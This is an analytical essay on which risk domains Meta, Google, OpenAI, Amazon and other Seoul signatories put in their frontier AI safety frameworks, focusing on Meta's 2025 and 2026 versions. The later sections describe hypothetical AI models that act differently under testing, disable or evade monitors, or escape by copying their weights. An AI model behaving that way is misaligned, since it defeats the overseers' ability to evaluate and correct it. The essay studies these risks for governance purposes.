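# Which risks Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and other Seoul signatories chose to assess

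## What the Seoul commitments asked for, and the lists that already existed

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company sets out how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI uses the name Preparedness Framework, and Microsoft uses Frontier Governance Framework. The idea came from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic published the first example in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

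Nine of the twelve companies published their frameworks after promising to do so. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. Four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a framework on severe risks in time for the next summit, in France in early 2025. None promised to cover any particular risk, and their frameworks differ. Meta's first framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Amazon's also covered nuclear and radiological weapons, and AI models that do the work of AI researchers. xAI's had a category for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system.

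### What it means for a risk to be on the list

A risk domain is a category of harm that a framework selects for assessment, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Listing a domain has practical consequences, for example in the biosecurity part of the first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024).

Google began by identifying ways a model could lead to harm. For example, non-experts do not know how to obtain or use many biological agents, so a model that taught them could enable an attack. Google then set a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the framework requires further tests or safeguards. A model would reach this one if it could significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Google planned to test for this ability before any model reached it. It aimed to repeat the tests whenever "effective compute" (one figure that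 combines model size, data and algorithmic progress) grew sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (the further training that follows a model's main training). If a model showed enough ability to pass the tests, Google would draw up a response plan that combined tighter security around the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run) with limits on what users could get out of the model. If those protections were not ready, Google committed to pausing deployment or development, or to adding other checks so that no model crossed the threshold without them.

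Many thresholds depend on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model compared with using existing tools. How much uplift a model provides therefore depends heavily on what counts as an existing tool. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) uses search engines and textbooks as the baseline. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models so that no developer could use another's dangerous model to justify its own. OpenAI later fixed its baseline for biological and chemical threats at the tools available in 2021. Amazon's baseline, in the passages that METR reproduces, is publicly available research and existing tools "such as internet search", which could easily include a rival's chatbot. On that reading, any single model provides less uplift as everyone's models become more capable.

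A risk that a company leaves off its list gets no threshold, scheduled tests or release condition under the framework, though the company may still deal with it elsewhere. Persuasion was one of four domains in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which scored each domain from low to critical and allowed OpenAI to deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. A model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" would have scored high, and OpenAI could not have released it. In 2025 OpenAI took persuasion off the list. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will instead handle it through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. These measures may be sensible, but none of them sets a threshold that can stop a release.

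### What the companies promised in Seoul

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains eight promises. In the second, companies undertake to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close their models come to them. They should explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. In the fourth, companies promise that, in the extreme, they will not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

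The Seoul commitments don't name any risk domains, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. They define "frontier AI" but not "severe risk". The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, gives one example of what companies might measure, the misuse of technology by bad actors, which narrows the choice very little. Companies may also choose what to base their thresholds on, including model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. Three of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison (Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's) have no capability thresholds.

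Each company was therefore free to choose its own domains and did not have to explain the choice. The duty to explain applies to thresholds, so a company that lists biological weapons must explain publicly where it drew the line, but one that leaves out manipulation need not say why. This gap partly explains why several of the later frameworks contain so little reasoning about what they omit.

The text places one indirect constraint on which risks companies choose. Thresholds should align with international agreements to which a company's home government is party, and companies should take input from "trusted actors", including those governments as appropriate. One could argue that the clause on international agreements points towards chemical and biological weapons, since each has a treaty and loss of control does not.

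The drafters probably left out risk domains deliberately, because they were working from a text that named some. The Seoul commitments' passage on current best practices follows, item by item and in the same order, the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The first item in both is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. In the White House version, companies test for misuse, harm to society and threats to national security, with "bio" and "cyber" as named examples. In the Seoul version, they red-team for "severe and novel threats", and the examples are gone. The published documents give no reason for the change, though it is presumably easier to get sixteen companies from several continents to sign a text without a list.

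Nine of the sixteen signatories were American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI), two were South Korean (Naver and Samsung Electronics) and two were from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). The other three were Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai were still missing from METR's list of published frameworks in December 2025. The signatories did not all have the same dangers in mind. In the press release, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, welcomed a growing focus on "the most pressing concerns", among which he named misinformation and disinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop, but not weapons.

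### Three lists already in print

A company that sat down to write a framework in the summer of 2024 had three models to work from.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published its policy first, on 19 September 2023. The policy covered only catastrophes, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. It identified two general sources of catastrophe. One was misuse, for example by people seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or planning cyberattacks. The other was autonomy and replication, since a model that spreads and acts against its designers' intentions could cause a catastrophe without any malicious user. Because it set such a high bar for harm, Anthropic left bias, misinformation and toxicity to other parts of its safety work.

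Anthropic had not yet developed tests for every risk on its list. It had a numerical test for autonomy, a 50% success rate across a set of tasks, but was still developing its tests for biological weapons. For cyberattacks and the other weapons, it only expected to start work with experts "in the near future".

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with four domains: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. Its stated reasons are mostly practical. It wanted a compact list, and separate domains let evaluators tune a model to reveal the worst it can do in each one, specialists build the tests, and engineers design narrow safeguards instead of broad, disruptive ones. These are good reasons for dividing risks into categories, but they would apply equally well to four different categories. OpenAI came closest to justifying these four when it said it aimed to find the minimal set of "tripwires"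 for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, though it added that the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

Google published its framework in May 2024, days before the summit. It covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Google justified this selection in one sentence, citing preliminary research that suggested future models were most likely to pose risks in these domains. It also gave a rationale for each of its seven thresholds, as OpenAI had for each of its risk levels. The rationale for machine-learning research is the least obvious, because a model that speeds up AI research may not hurt anyone directly. Google's concern was that malicious actors could use such a model to build systems with the other dangerous capabilities sooner. OpenAI covered the same ability under model autonomy, so the two companies' headings differ partly because they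 categorized it differently.

Companies also used the same word for rather different risks, and "autonomy" is the best example. Google defined the domain as the misuse of models that can act over long periods, while Anthropic was worried about models that nobody was misusing.

Google left chemical, radiological and nuclear risks off its list but noted that its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, already tested models for them. Google named these risks as candidates for a later version, together with AI systems that act adversarially against humans. An omission from a framework is therefore weak evidence that a company ignores a risk, and better evidence that it has made no commitment on that risk.

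The three lists were also not independent of one another. Google's first footnote cites Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which describes how companies can set risk thresholds in advance and commit to specific safeguards at each. Anthropic thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for substantial advice.

### The lists that governments had put forward

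Companies could also borrow from government lists of risks, the earliest of which is in the White House commitments of July 2023. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were among the seven companies that made those commitments, so they had accepted a list of risks about a year and a half before they published their first frameworks, which they wrote after Seoul. Under the red-teaming commitment, the seven companies agreed to give "significant attention" to five areas, which cover biological, chemical and radiological risks but not nuclear weapons.

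The G7 countries issued the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. It covers seven areas and shares much of its wording with the American document. Both describe systems that "lower barriers to entry" for weapons, note that cyber capabilities can have defensive uses, and mention models that "self-replicate". The G7 restored nuclear weapons to the list and added models that train other models, threats to democratic values, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

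On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies made their promise, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Its list of severe risks is much shorter. Ministers recognised that such risks could come from models that meaningfully help non-state actors to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and from models that evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating without permission. They named neither cyberattacks nor nuclear weapons as severe risks. They planned to define the dangerous capabilities more fully with companies and researchers, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit, so the companies had promised to set thresholds for severe risks while governments were still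 working out what those risks were.

| List | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy or evading oversight | Also named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Biological, chemical, radiological | Yes | Self-replication | Tool use and control of physical systems; bias and discrimination |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | CBRN | Yes | Autonomy and replication | – |
| Hiroshima Process, October 2023 | CBRN | Yes | Self-replication | Training other models; critical infrastructure; bias and privacy; disinformation; chain reactions |
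| OpenAI, December 2023 | CBRN | Yes | Model autonomy, including AI research | Persuasion |
| Google, May 2024 | Biological | Yes | Autonomy | Machine-learning research |
| AI Seoul Summit ministers, May 2024 | Chemical, biological | No | Evading human oversight | – |

All six lists include biological weapons, and five include cyberattacks. If two companies both chose these domains in 2025, that is almost no evidence that one copied the other, since either could have taken them from the White House, the G7 or Anthropic. Rarer items are more informative, such as AI research, which only Google had given its own heading, and persuasion, which only OpenAI had. Shared phrasing is better evidence than shared headings, but it can also come from a common source, as when the G7 reused wording from the White House.

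### From Seoul to the revisions of 2026

- **June 2024.** Naver, the South Korean internet company, completed the first framework by a Seoul signatory that did not already have one: NAVER's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) carries the date 17 June.
- **July 2024.** Magic, a start-up that builds coding models and was not among the original sixteen, had an "AGI Readiness Policy" in print by early July. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 378*, quoted its four areas of concern: cyberattacks, AI research, autonomous replication and, "potentially", biological weapons.
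- **February and March 2025.** The Paris summit, officially the AI Action Summit, brought the main wave, with frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA and a draft from xAI. The UK government added further signatories on 7 February, and by March METR counted twelve companies with frameworks.
- **Later in 2025.** OpenAI cut its tracked domains from four to three. The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July, and xAI replaced its draft with a finished framework.
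- **2026.** California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January. Meta replaced its framework with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds loss of control to its earlier domains. Naver rebuilt its own around services in NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*. Anthropic, which had started the series with version 1.0, reached version 3.4 on 8 July.

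## Meta in 2025: starting from outcomes, and stopping at cyber, chemical and biological risk

Meta (2025) published its *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February, a week before the Paris summit. It covers two risk domains, cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, fewer than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each listed before Seoul. It omits nuclear weapons, persuasion and loss of control. But Meta gave more reasons for its choice than the other three had, because it published four tests that a risk must pass to be included. Readers can therefore try to work out which test an omitted risk fails.

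### From a catastrophe to a test

Meta starts from the outcomes it wants to prevent and works backwards in four steps, whereas earlier frameworks mostly set their thresholds by what a model can do.

Meta starts by listing catastrophic outcomes, meaning large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harms to humanity that access to a frontier model could directly bring about. The first, Cyber 1, is an automated break-in at a large company that follows security best practice, such as keeping its software up to date and requiring multi-factor authentication.

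The second step is threat modelling. Meta's experts, and outside experts where needed, work out how different people could use a model to cause the outcome, and write this up as one or more threat scenarios. In the scenario for Cyber 1, a model runs the whole attack. It gets into a company's network, finds sensitive data, gains wider access and then steals the most valuable secrets or holds them to ransom, either quickly or for much less than criminals charge for the same service.

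Third, Meta lists the enabling capabilities, the abilities a model would need to carry out the scenario. Its published example for Cyber 1 is solving complex "capture the flag" challenges as reliably as a professional. In these challenges, the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

Meta tests the model only after that, first checking whether it has all the enabling capabilities. If any are missing, Meta concludes that the model cannot carry out the scenario and continues training. If all are present, it runs harder evaluations to find out whether the model could carry out the scenario.

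Meta uses the results to assign the model one of three risk levels. A moderate-risk model gives no significant uplift towards any scenario, and Meta may release it. A high-risk model gives significant uplift but not enough to carry out a scenario, and Meta will not release it unless safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. A critical-risk model would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario in a way that Meta cannot mitigate in the planned deployment, and Meta stops developing it. Meta sets no numerical thresholds for these levels because it considers the science of evaluation too weak. Instead, experts deliberate and senior staff approve the final assessment.

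Meta can lower a model's rating from critical to high, although a high rating still rules out release. When a model is rated critical, Meta pauses development and looks for other barriers that would still stop an attacker, because carrying out a scenario does not necessarily cause the catastrophe. If it finds any, it adds them to the framework as new scenarios and tests the model again.

Meta works backwards from outcomes mainly because capabilities change quickly and have good uses as well as bad ones, while the outcomes worth preventing stay much the same. It wants to avoid "over-ascribing risk" to a model just because the model has a particular ability, such as a good knowledge of chemistry. That seems sensible, but the approach differs less from other frameworks in practice than it appears to, because Meta still considers capabilities at the third step and ends up testing for hacking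 skill much as other developers do.

### The six outcomes

The framework contains six outcomes, three in each domain, with eight threat scenarios between them.

| Outcome | What Meta wants to prevent | Threat scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1 | An automated break-in, from start to finish, at a large company with best-practice defences | A model runs the whole attack, cheaply or quickly |
| Cyber 2 | Automated discovery and use of critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them | A model finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find |
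| Cyber 3 | Widespread economic damage through long-running fraud and scams | A model automates whole scams, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money |
| CB 1 | People with low or moderate skill obtain known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons | Small groups gain the scientific ability; small groups can reliably do the laboratory work |
| CB 2 | Highly skilled people obtain high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known ones | A well-resourced group produces a high-impact agent at scale; such a group improves a lesser agent to match one |
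| CB 3 | Highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities | A group with extensive resources speeds up work on a new agent |

The attackers in every scenario are human, and for chemical and biological risks Meta also specifies how skilled they are. Their skill matters for testing because a model that teaches graduate-level chemistry to a beginner may not help an expert.

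Meta earned some credit for publishing its scenarios. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI developers manage risk. Meta came fourth overall with 21%, but first for risk modelling with 41%. Stelling and colleagues also wanted to see the individual steps on each path to catastrophe and the scenarios that Meta considered but did not prioritise. Those scenarios matter more for understanding Meta's list, because without them readers can't tell what its threat modelling ruled out.

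### What "uniquely enable" means

Meta says a model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This is a demanding standard. The Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), asked whether a model would still meet it if another model or a small group of human experts could do the same thing. By Meta's definition it probably would not, since the scenario could then occur without Meta's model.

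The advocacy group also objected that a model must have all the enabling capabilities to qualify, so one that helped with a single important step would not count. This criticism is fair for the critical level. The high level could still cover such a model, because it includes significant help with "key capabilities or tasks", but it is unclear how this fits with a first round of testing that looks for the full set of enabling capabilities.

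The reasoning behind the standard also overlooks what rivals' models can already do. Meta argues that each scenario describes an essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so if its model does not uniquely enable the scenario, that part "is still a barrier" and nobody can use the model to cause the outcome. This follows if the model is too weak to enable the scenario. But a capable model also fails the test if a rival's model has already removed the barrier, and people could then use either model to complete that part of the path.

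The high level has a similar weakness because it depends on uplift, which Meta measures against people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". Anthropic's 2023 baseline left out other companies' models to avoid this problem.

Meta compared Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters, with three open models that people could already download: Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. It ran the same tests on every model. The assessment covered four of the six outcomes, leaving out Cyber 3 and CB 3. *CWM* (2025), the paper on the model, summarises the assessment, and Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the details.

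Given ten attempts at each of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, CWM solved 10 and the other models solved between 7 and 11. Meta also tested the models on ten practice machines from a hacking-training platform, and none of the four fully broke into any of them. In biology and chemistry, CWM again performed at or below the level of the others. Meta concluded that releasing CWM was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks, and rated the model as moderate risk.

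The conclusion was probably right, since CWM was weak at hacking by any standard. But the comparison alone would have given the same result if all four models had solved every challenge. Meta also did not retrain CWM to remove its safety training or improve its harmful abilities, which anyone with the weights can try to do. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and left this kind of test for future assessments.

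There is a good argument for a relative standard, because a fixed baseline may hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. But a relative standard's moving baseline may allow "risk creep", in which the accepted level of risk gradually rises. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Meta, described this choice in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Meta clearly chose the moving baseline in its 2025 framework. In April 2026, it replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" as its main standard.

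### The four tests

The standard above decides whether a model is too dangerous to develop further. A separate set of tests decides whether an outcome belongs in the framework in the first place, and Meta seeks to include only those that pass all four:

- *Plausible.* Meta must be able to identify a causal pathway to the outcome and define at least one threat scenario along it that it can simulate.
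- *Catastrophic.* The harm would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- *Net new.* People cannot currently bring about the outcome as described, "at that scale/ by that threat actor/ for that cost", using existing tools and resources.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable.* Once the outcome happens, people feel its catastrophic effects immediately, or the effects are inevitable because there is no feasible way to remedy them.

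Three of the four criteria are worded the same in the 2026 version. The exception is "net new", where Meta added that the existing tools and resources do not include general-purpose AI. This fixes a problem with the 2025 wording, under which an outcome was arguably no longer new once any company's model made it achievable. Meta had said that it might remove outcomes that stopped meeting its criteria, so it could have dropped a risk from its list because a model had made the outcome achievable.

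### Running four risks through the tests

Meta has not published its reasoning for including or excluding any outcome. The table below applies the tests to four candidates. Only the inclusion of the first is Meta's own decision, and the individual entries are all inferences from Meta's wording.

| Candidate | Plausible | Catastrophic | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
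| Biological weapon made by low-skilled people | Passes | Passes | Passes, because of who the attackers are | Passes |
| Nuclear weapon made by a terrorist group | Doubtful | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Mass persuasion | Doubtful | Depends on the outcome | Depends on the description | Probably fails |
| Loss of control | Doubtful | Passes | Passes | Passes |

**Biological weapons.** Meta lists this outcome as CB 1, so it evidently thinks the outcome meets its criteria. The outcome is plausible because Meta can simulate parts of the pathway, for example by testing whether a model can set out a complete laboratory protocol. States have made biological weapons before, so the outcome counts as new only because Meta specified people with low or moderate skill. A released pathogen may take days to make anyone ill, but nobody can undo the release. Meta's description is odd only in calling the weapons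 "medium-impact" and the outcome catastrophic, though a medium-impact weapon could presumably still kill a great many people.

A nuclear explosion would meet Meta's tests of being catastrophic and instantaneous. It would also be net new if the outcome is a terrorist group building a bomb, since none has done so. Meta didn't explain in 2025 why it left nuclear weapons out, but in 2026 it said that the bottleneck is access to materials rather than the expert knowledge a model could provide. Nuclear risk therefore presumably fails the remaining test, plausibility, because a group without the materials couldn't build a bomb even with a model's help.

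That is a reasonable view, but the 2025 framework does not clearly require it. Meta's scenarios need to cover only an essential part of the pathway, and designing a device is surely essential. Meta also says it may consider an attacker's access to restricted materials when it evaluates a model. It could therefore have listed the outcome and then rated its models low-risk because uranium is hard to get.

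In mass persuasion, a government or political movement uses a model to change the beliefs of millions of people. Part of this is easy to simulate, and OpenAI had a four-level scale for persuasion in 2023, but the path from persuasive messages to a catastrophe is much harder to trace. Propaganda is old, so the outcome would count as new only if the description specified, say, one person doing the work of a state agency for a few hundred dollars. Mass persuasion probably fails the fourth test, because beliefs tend to change gradually and people can argue back. A stolen election is a possible counterexample, since the result arrives in one night and may be very hard to reverse.

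**Loss of control** means that people permanently lose the ability to direct or shut down a powerful AI system. This outcome is irremediable almost by definition, and it is also new and potentially catastrophic. The doubt is again about plausibility, because in early 2025 it was difficult to specify the whole path from a misbehaving model to a disaster. Parts of that path were testable, however, and Anthropic had already set a numerical test for autonomy in its 2023 policy.

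Meta's definition of threat modelling is a better explanation than the four tests for why it left out loss of control. Meta defined threat modelling as working out how "different threat actors could leverage frontier AI" to produce a catastrophe. An AI system may escape control without any such actor, so this method would never have produced the scenario for the tests to reject. Meta's 2026 changes fit this explanation, because it added loss of control and removed threat actors from the definition but kept the four tests almost unchanged.

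Meta included fraud as Cyber 3, although it appears to fail two of the criteria, "net new" and "instantaneous". Criminals already run scams on an enormous scale. The scams Meta has in mind involve "grooming", in which the criminal slowly wins the victim's trust, and the economic damage builds up one victim at a time. Meta addresses the first criterion by specifying that automation makes the scams much cheaper than services on the black market. It is less clear how fraud meets the second, unless the reasoning is that victims rarely recover their money.

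Fraud is also a form of persuasion. If automated grooming can pass the tests when the aim is to take people's savings, it is not obvious why it must fail them when the aim is to change their votes. The tests leave a lot of room for judgement, and the result depends heavily on how someone describes the outcome.

### Urgent risks and "theoretical" ones

Meta defends the short list by arguing that starting from outcomes lets it identify the most urgent ones and concentrate on avoiding them, instead of spreading its efforts over "a wide range of theoretical risks" that the technology it is building may never pose. In *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, which announced the framework, Meta added that prioritising the areas on the list lets it protect national security while promoting innovation. Meta also wanted to continue releasing open weights, which may have given it a motive to keep the list short.

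The argument about priorities has some merit. Specialists in biosecurity are scarce, and a test for a vaguely described danger can easily measure nothing. A framework that can stop a release also needs checkable conditions. If Meta had listed "harm to democracy" without a scenario, its staff would have had no good way to tell when a model had reached the threshold.

Meta's tests select risks partly by how well people understand them. Because Meta requires a scenario it can simulate, it leaves out any danger that nobody yet knows how to simulate, however severe. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed four very similar features: heightened marginal risk, severity and scale, credibility, and velocity and irreversibility. But for credibility it asked only for a credible pathway to extreme harm, not a simulation, and it noted that an unlikely risk can still be credible. It named advanced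 autonomous behaviour as an area of emerging consensus, alongside cyberattacks and all four kinds of CBRN weapon, while acknowledging that autonomy lacked established methods of assessment.

Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI's criteria, which include a requirement that risks be measurable, are very similar to Meta's, but OpenAI tracks AI research as a risk. Meta mentions automated AI research only as something that might make a model more capable and should therefore be allowed for when preparing a test. So the criteria alone cannot explain Meta's list. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 10% for justifying its exclusions, because Meta never links an excluded risk to the criterion it fails.

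They also gave Meta zero for looking for unknown risks, which seems too harsh. They wanted open-ended red-teaming, which Meta does not promise. But Meta does commit to periodic workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes, and says that these might lie in "entirely novel risk domains". The weakness is that any outcome the experts identify would still have to pass the same four tests.

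Gradual harms are hard to fit to Meta's tests. If companies and governments handed more and more decisions to AI systems until nobody could check them, no single model would be the cause. Each new model would make things only slightly worse, so it would be difficult to say which of them had enabled anything new. There would also be no moment of impact. A slow outcome can still pass the fourth test if it is irremediable, but this kind of harm can be remedied for most of its course, and by the time it clearly qualifies it may be too late for a framework to help. The tests don't exclude every gradual harm by definition, but they do exclude those that people could still correct, even if nobody is likely to.

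### Where the other risks go

In 2025 Meta described the framework as one component of a wider governance programme, limited to catastrophes that arise directly from developing or releasing a model, and said that it also assesses other risks. In the 2026 version, Meta acknowledges more explicitly that some catastrophic harms may fail the framework's tests, for example because they "unfold gradually" or are partly remediable. It calls these harms serious and says that other safety and integrity processes deal with them.

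This is a significant concession, because it means Meta can consider a harm catastrophic and still set no threshold for it. Meta does not say in either version which process would handle a persuasive model, or whether that process could block a release.

The CWM assessment is some evidence that the wider work exists. Although the 2025 framework did not require it, Meta also ran a preliminary test of the model's "misaligned propensities", tendencies to behave in ways its developers do not want. CWM showed undesirable tendencies about as often as most of the open models compared, while gpt-oss-120b showed them much less often. Meta published the result and plans to expand this kind of testing, but nothing in the framework would have required it to hold back the release if the result had been worse.

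## Meta in 2026: loss of control added, nuclear risk still left out

On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new version adds loss of control as a third domain, alongside cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. It also lists two "emerging" areas, physical autonomy and radiological and nuclear risk, which Meta considers worth investigating but does not yet use to rate a model.

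Meta lists the main changes in a log at the end of the document. It now rates a model mainly by whether it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning it would be a material factor in the outcome. The old standard, "uniquely enable", still applies in one part of the critical level. A model that helps with a single important step can meet the new standard, which largely answers the Center for AI Policy's objection to the 2025 wording.

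Meta also widened the range of models it assesses. The 2025 framework covered only models that exceeded the most advanced existing ones, so a company catching up with its rivals could have exempted most of its models. The framework now covers a model if it is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in a listed domain, or if Meta used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.

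Some of the changes are missing from the log. In Cyber 1, the company under attack now needs to have only the defences typical of its kind, whereas the 2025 version required best practice. CB 2, which covered only biological weapons, now also covers high-impact chemical weapons. Both changes make it easier for a model to reach a threshold. Meta promises to justify each update in the log, but the entries for version 2 only describe the changes. Any reasons Meta gives are in the body of the document.

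### Starting from failures of control

Meta's method is to start from a catastrophe and work backwards. This is difficult for loss of control because, as Meta accepts, many of the harms an uncontrolled AI system might cause, and their timing, may be impossible to foresee. Meta therefore starts from an earlier point, the loss of control itself, and asks which safeguards would have to fail before it could happen. It counts a situation as loss of control only if people have no feasible way to regain control.

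Meta explained more of its reasoning in the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, which covers the first model it released under the new framework. Meta's researchers sorted the ways control could be lost into three groups: a gradual erosion of oversight, misaligned behaviour that nobody detects, and very rapid progress in capabilities. Many of these paths led through the same two "chokepoints", safety tests before deployment and automated monitoring afterwards. Meta argues that if both hold, many of the paths to catastrophe become much narrower.

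The framework therefore lists two outcomes for this domain, each with two threat scenarios:

- **Loss of Control 1.** Meta can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deploying it. This could happen because AI development accelerates until new abilities appear faster than anyone can test them, or because models behave differently in tests than in real use.
- **Loss of Control 2.** Meta can no longer monitor a model in operation, because the model disables the monitors or adapts its behaviour to avoid them.

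Meta added automated AI research to its list under the first outcome, not as a separate domain. Meta is concerned that its own testers would fall behind, whereas Google's concern in 2024 was that malicious actors could use a model that can automate AI research to build dangerous systems sooner.

Testing has two stages, as it does for cyberattacks. Meta first uses fairly simple tasks to check whether a model has the minimum abilities a scenario requires, such as working alone on long software projects. If it does, Meta tests it on harder, more realistic tasks. Meta also measures propensities, because a model that can deceive its testers may not tend to do so.

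### Whether the new domain passes Meta's own tests

Meta still seeks to include only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The two loss-of-control outcomes easily qualify as plausible and net new. Meta chose them partly because it could measure the paths to them, and they could not occur without general-purpose AI.

It is much less clear that they are catastrophic. A company that cannot evaluate its next model has lost important information, but nobody has been hurt, and it can still decide not to release the model. To connect such outcomes to catastrophe, Meta assumes in a footnote that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize" once an AI system ceases to perform as intended. It adds that nobody can realistically expect an AI system in this situation always to perform as intended. That is hard to dispute, but it shows only that the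 system would malfunction at some point, and most malfunctions are not catastrophic.

The word "eventually" also means that the harm is not immediate, so it must be irremediable to pass the fourth test. Loss of control is irremediable by Meta's definition, but the two listed failures are not, because a developer that can no longer monitor a model can switch it off or build better monitors. The domain passes all four tests if they apply to the final loss of control, but probably fails two if they apply to the outcomes Meta lists. Meta seems aware of the difficulty, since it calls this a "relatively distinct approach" and justifies it separately.

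Meta was probably right to include loss of control anyway, and the tests need to change. A company that waits until it can describe the whole catastrophe might wait too long, and it can already check whether its monitors work. But the exception weakens the case for leaving other risks out. Meta could include mass manipulation in the same way, by naming a measurable failure, such as platforms losing the ability to detect networks of fake accounts, and assuming that serious harm would eventually follow.

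Meta describes two further failures of control that it is not ready to include. In one, people can no longer review or override AI decisions effectively, perhaps because long reliance on AI has eroded their skills. The four tests handle this kind of gradual harm worst. In the other, a model escapes containment by copying its weights elsewhere or acquiring money and computing power. This second omission is surprising because Meta had already agreed to examine self-replication in the White House commitments of 2023.

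### Nuclear risk and physical autonomy

Meta says it keeps the emerging areas out of its ratings because the methods for evaluating them are too immature. For nuclear weapons, it argues instead that the main bottleneck is access to materials, not expert information. If so, better tests would make little difference. Meta is still consulting experts on whether and how to test for nuclear risk.

This argument does not cover radiological weapons, which Meta places in the same category. A dirty bomb uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material of the kind hospitals and factories handle every day. It would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear explosion or an epidemic, which may be a good reason to leave it out, but Meta does not give this reason.

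Physical autonomy covers AI systems that control machines and infrastructure, such as drone swarms, robots, power grids and water treatment plants. The immaturity of the tests does explain why this risk was left out. Meta has already drafted a sample outcome (large-scale death, injury or damage to property) and a sample scenario in which someone uses a model to automate an attack with commercial drones. It also suggests a first test, in which a model must fly a simulated drone from down the street to a particular piece of furniture inside a house. A model that failed such tasks in a simple simulation presumably couldn't do them in reality. Physical autonomy therefore looks closer to joining the list than nuclear risk does.

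### Scams are on the list, but manipulation is not

Meta does not list harmful manipulation, the use of a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, as a domain or an emerging area. The EU Code of Practice, which Meta refused to sign, requires companies to assess this risk.

The omission is harder to understand because large-scale fraud and scams remain on the list as Cyber 3. One ability Meta looks for under Cyber 3 is creating and running tens of thousands of realistic social media and financial accounts while evading detection. A propaganda campaign would need much the same ability, at least for the social media accounts. But Meta's threshold depends on whether the result is "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", so the same ability would not count if the only danger were propaganda.

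For Muse Spark, Meta tested the skills behind such scams in long simulated conversations and found the model roughly as capable as comparable ones. It measured other behaviour related to manipulation outside the framework, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Muse Spark was sycophantic in 62.9% of cases on Meta's internal test, compared with 47.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but no result on that test could have raised the model's risk level.

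### From "theoretical" to "less substantiated" risks

In 2025 Meta defended its method as a way to avoid spreading its efforts over theoretical risks. The 2026 method has the same four steps and nearly the same criteria, and Meta still claims that it directs effort to the highest priorities. But Meta now adds that the method allows "systematic evaluation of emergent, less substantiated risks".

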